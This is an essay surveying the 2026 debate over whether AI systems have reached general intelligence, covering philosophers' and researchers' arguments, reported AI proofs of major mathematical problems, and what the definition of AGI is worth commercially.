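Some of the confusion comes from mixing up how good a system is with how broad it is, which Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate, because people could ask them for almost anything. Two veterans of the field disagree with him. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, who proposed the ten-component example with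 Wigmore, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. That is a better objection to calling Astra superintelligent than to calling it general, because a machine that only matched Goertzel's abilities would still be very general.

### The argument that it is already here

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in the journal Nature that current language models are generally intelligent. Their starting point, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. People are the clearest example, while a pocket calculator does not qualify, however quickly it does arithmetic. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

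Chen and colleagues' main argument is that it is only fair to judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert work such as winning Olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. In February, Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two. They don't require perfection, knowledge of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking, because no person is perfect or knows everything, and the human brain is only one possible design.

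Several philosophers objected in the discussion at Daily Nous. Daniel Story noted that the definition seems to shift. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call that standard biased towards humans when critics mention tasks that need a body. Even if moving a hand is not a cognitive task, as they could reply, judging from a picture whether a chair will fit through a door is one, and models are still weak at visual tasks.

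Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour at all. In principle, an enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible input would pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, which is part of our evidence. Maudlin compared this to recognising an apple. A quick look is normally enough, but not in a shop where people have been making convincing fakes.

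The table shows that good behaviour and intelligence are not the same by definition, but it poorly explains what current models do, since nobody could have listed the proof of a theorem before it was proved. The comparison with fruit is harder to answer, and it explains why a perfect arithmetic score means less from a calculator than from a job applicant. But an examiner who lacks background knowledge can compensate by testing a wider variety of tasks, and Chen and colleagues rely on that variety rather than on any single score.

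### Marcus and his co-authors

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. They prefer older definitions of the term, which require flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including new ones. Benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train on the tests or on close copies. People can also be easy to fool. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The chatbot Eugene Goostman passed a version of this test by posing as a 13-year-old boy, which made the gaps in its knowledge seem natural.

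They also argue that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Pigeons that had learned to pick out photographs of people could also do it with new photographs, but this didn't show that pigeons can reason about other things. In a more recent comparison, language models and people often agreed on how reliable a news source was, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident verdicts.

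Deep Blue and Watson support the claim about entailment. But Chen and colleagues wrote that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates, so the disagreement is about how much evidence there is. Some of the reply's evidence is now out of date. It cites workplace studies from 2023 and a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in ten years. It also says that models struggle with long tasks, but METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. The objection that models depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work has held up better. OpenAI's researchers still choose what to investigate, and Mollick, who judges Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, had to point out its failures of taste.

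### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that general intelligence is itself a badly defined target. They argue that evolution made people good at surviving in the physical world, and that we feel general only because we don't notice the tasks we can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Programs that play far better than he does run on ordinary computers and are not especially hard to write, so he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

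Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

That is true, but most possible problems, such as reproducing a particular random list of a billion digits, interest no one. A person's failure at that task has no bearing on whether a machine could run an office. Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of quibbling over a word, and they answer that how a field defines its goal affects what researchers build. That is a good reason not to make imitation of humans the goal. But "most of the tasks people do" can still be tested, because researchers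 can draw up a sample of those tasks. GDPval is such a sample, covering 44 occupations.

Their own goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to do anything humans can do better than they do it, as well as useful things they cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This is a surprising goal for advocates of specialisation, because a system that could learn every human task would be as general as almost anyone has asked for. They answer that it should specialise as it learns, with one AI folding proteins and another folding laundry.

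They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is better than the others on average over all possible problems. But the tasks people care about have a great deal in common, so one method can do well on most of them. Their argument is stronger for a network of fixed size. Gato, for example, did worse at Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on those games.

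*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects experiments that suggest human skill is narrower than it looks. In one from 1980, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it without being told that the story was relevant. In another of the experiments, 76 per cent of people given a hint found at least part of the solution. Other researchers changed the rules of bridge and found that experts had more trouble adapting than novices.

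Kilov concludes that if such brittle experts count as intelligent, then a machine made of millions of specialised modules should too. But a bridge expert can take up surgery or accounting, while a machine with a fixed set of modules can't add new ones. If the machine can make new modules as needed, that ability would be general even if every module were narrow.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI moves up a single scale, from narrow through human-level to superhuman. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Nobody has a correct list of all possible goals or a correct way to weight them, so any overall score is partly arbitrary.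 (GPT-5's score on the ten-ability scale, for instance, depended on the averaging rule.)

Familiar intelligence, in their terms, has the pattern of strengths and weaknesses we are used to in people. AI is likely to have strange intelligence, which combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes few people would make, sometimes in the same subject. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't by itself show that an image classifier lacks general intelligence, since people have blind spots too and fall for optical illusions. A high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has general intelligence either, because the link between IQ puzzles and other abilities was found in humans and may not hold for machines.

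Chilson and Schwitzgebel object only to conclusions drawn from one task or a few, so their argument doesn't make claims about AI untestable. A long and varied list of failures would still count against a system. Their warning about successes may be a little too strong for language models, whose scores on different tests correlate more closely than people's do. But those correlations come mostly from short questions with checkable answers, so they would be a poor basis for predicting a model's skill at design from its skill at proofs.

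### Mathematics in late 2026

All four positions predate the autumn of 2026, when AI began to solve famous mathematical problems in large numbers. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most of the broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly finding exceptions.

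One of the October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that they are all on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved that none lies in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). If all the zeros are on the centre line, the limit is roughly √*x*. For *x* = 10¹⁶, the first limit is about 100 trillion and the second is about 100 million.

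On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found working with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day by running it through several checking programs.

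The same month brought what VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) calls near-simultaneous proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes. The result, from Anthropic and OpenAI, is known as VP ≠ VNP and concerns how many steps a calculation needs. Take a square grid of numbers:

| | |
|---|---|
| *a* | *b* |
| *c* | *d* |

Its determinant is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids, each product takes one number from every row and every column. The determinant subtracts half of the products, while the permanent adds them all. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand multiplications. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the new proofs show that none exists. As the grid grows, the number of additions and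 multiplications the permanent needs outgrows every fixed power of the grid's width.

### One win or many?

These count as many wins if each subject is counted separately. Prime numbers and the study of how much computation a problem requires are different fields, and a person who has mastered one may know little about the other. But every task was to find an argument for or against a precisely stated claim, so they can also be counted as one win at a single type of work. Researchers can define a component as broadly or as finely as they like, so the count alone won't settle whether a system is generally intelligent.

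A more useful test, which separated GPT-3 from Deep Blue, is how much the developers have to change between problems. OpenAI obtained most of its October results with one standard procedure, though the result on the zeta function needed something else. The mathematician Roman Sauer found that two of the solutions used a technique he had used in his own work, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the two problems "could not be farther apart". The old specialist machines could not carry a method from one problem to a distant one, and most people in the tumour experiment failed to do so without a hint. The mathematical results can fairly be described as a single win, far broader than chess but still confined to work with exact questions and checkable answers.

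The first-step fallacy is a warning that solved problems tend to be the easy ones, and a model given 4,000 problems will solve those that suit it. This selection is less of a worry with the Riemann hypothesis than with earlier wins, because the hypothesis was famous as a test long before any machine could attempt it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says a proof was the result people most often named in advance as a warning sign. He says that a week earlier forecasters expected it in 2035. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including AI research.

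Chen and colleagues can count these results as evidence for their highest level, at least in mathematics. Their claim of general intelligence doesn't depend on these results, because they had already made it about models that couldn't achieve any of them.

Mathematics fits the argument of Marcus and his co-authors less well. They had dismissed earlier AI proofs of problems posed by Paul Erdős partly because some of those problems had gone unsolved through obscurity, but the Riemann hypothesis is famous. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but compares it to Deep Blue's victory. He stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already written in Lean. Medicine and business have no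 comparable library.

Marcus is right that few other fields can check their results so easily, but the rest of the comparison is weaker. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and OpenAI's model solved hundreds of problems at about three hours each, so months of expert guidance are unlikely to explain the results. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Claude, unlike Deep Blue, also has other uses, such as writing software and planning businesses.

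Goldfeder and colleagues could say that mathematics, like Carlsen's chess, is something people admire but, as machines have shown, do badly. By their measure, how fast the models learn a new subject matters more than the proofs. But they have to explain why general language models, rather than specialised theorem provers, produced results like these. A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis while related systems miscount steaming mugs is just what Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted, so they have little to explain. They would warn against inferring anything about contract negotiation from either result.

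### When solved tasks stop counting

Enthusiasts often complain that critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. This is known as the AI effect, and its best-known slogan is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that chess mattered much less in discussions of intelligence after 1997, and that hardly anyone noticed when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine intelligence in this way to keep themselves special.

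Sometimes the critics have learned that a task needs less than people had thought. Deep Blue won at chess by fast search, although the game had seemed to need something like human judgement. Eugene Goostman's conversations also needed less than they had seemed to, as did the task of spotting open outlines, which a network managed by looking at small squares of the picture. In each case, the evidence comes from how the machine worked or what it failed to do next, so it doesn't depend on the critics' reluctance.

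Critics who offer no such evidence are being evasive. Calling a result "just computation" is no argument, because everything a computer does is computation, so the phrase would rule out any machine in advance. It is also evasive to add a requirement after the machine has succeeded, particularly one that most people would fail. Some people complained that OpenAI's October results had no practical use, though nobody had required practical use of human proofs of the same theorems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct use either, but says the complaint misunderstands how mathematics progresses.

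The Riemann proof is harder to classify. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people understanding, which 17 million lines of code do not. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Philosophers had already made a similar complaint in the 1970s, when a computer checked well over a thousand cases to prove that four colours are enough for any map. But the complaint is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't show that finding the argument was easy.

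Nobody yet knows whether finding the proof took less intelligence than people had thought. With chess, anyone could read the program. Here the program is a neural network that nobody fully understands, and its explanation of the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. The comparison with Deep Blue will look better if mathematicians find that most of those pages are routine checking, and worse if they find new ideas. The model may also have mostly combined known techniques, as Terence Tao said of the earlier Erdős proofs. Critics would then have to decide whether doing so is a lesser ability than they had supposed or much of what mathematicians do.

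How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, calls mathematics arguably the hardest human mental endeavour, and people once thought much the same of chess. Yet such tasks are often easier for machines than recognising a cup, which is known as Moravec's paradox.

### Facts and words

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to their question may be yes in one sense and no in another. Much of the debate depends on which sense people choose, but some of it concerns facts that researchers can discover.

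| Disagreement | About facts or words? |
|---|---|
| Can current models do most of the intellectual work people do? | Facts. Trials on real jobs can answer it. |
| Will success in mathematics carry over to work that is hard to check? | Facts, and the early evidence is that it does so only partly. |
| Do models reach their answers as people do? | Facts, though whether it matters is partly about words. |
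| Must a general intelligence have a body or its own goals? | Words. Both sides agree that language models normally wait for a request. |
| Is a slow learner less intelligent than a fast one with the same skill? | Words. How much practice a model needs is a fact. |
| Are human beings general? | Mostly words. Both sides agree on what people can and can't do. |

If general capability means competence across most of the tasks people do, including unfamiliar ones, the best models of late 2026 come close for work done on a computer but are further off for physical work. They are much more general than any earlier system. Even in computer work, though, they do badly at much freelance design, often fail to notice when their own work is poor, and don't keep learning from experience as an employee does.

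The definition of AGI can also be worth a lot of money. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and that a panel of experts would check any announcement that it had. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By that definition, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count for very little, and the panel would have to look at how well the systems do ordinary jobs without supervision.
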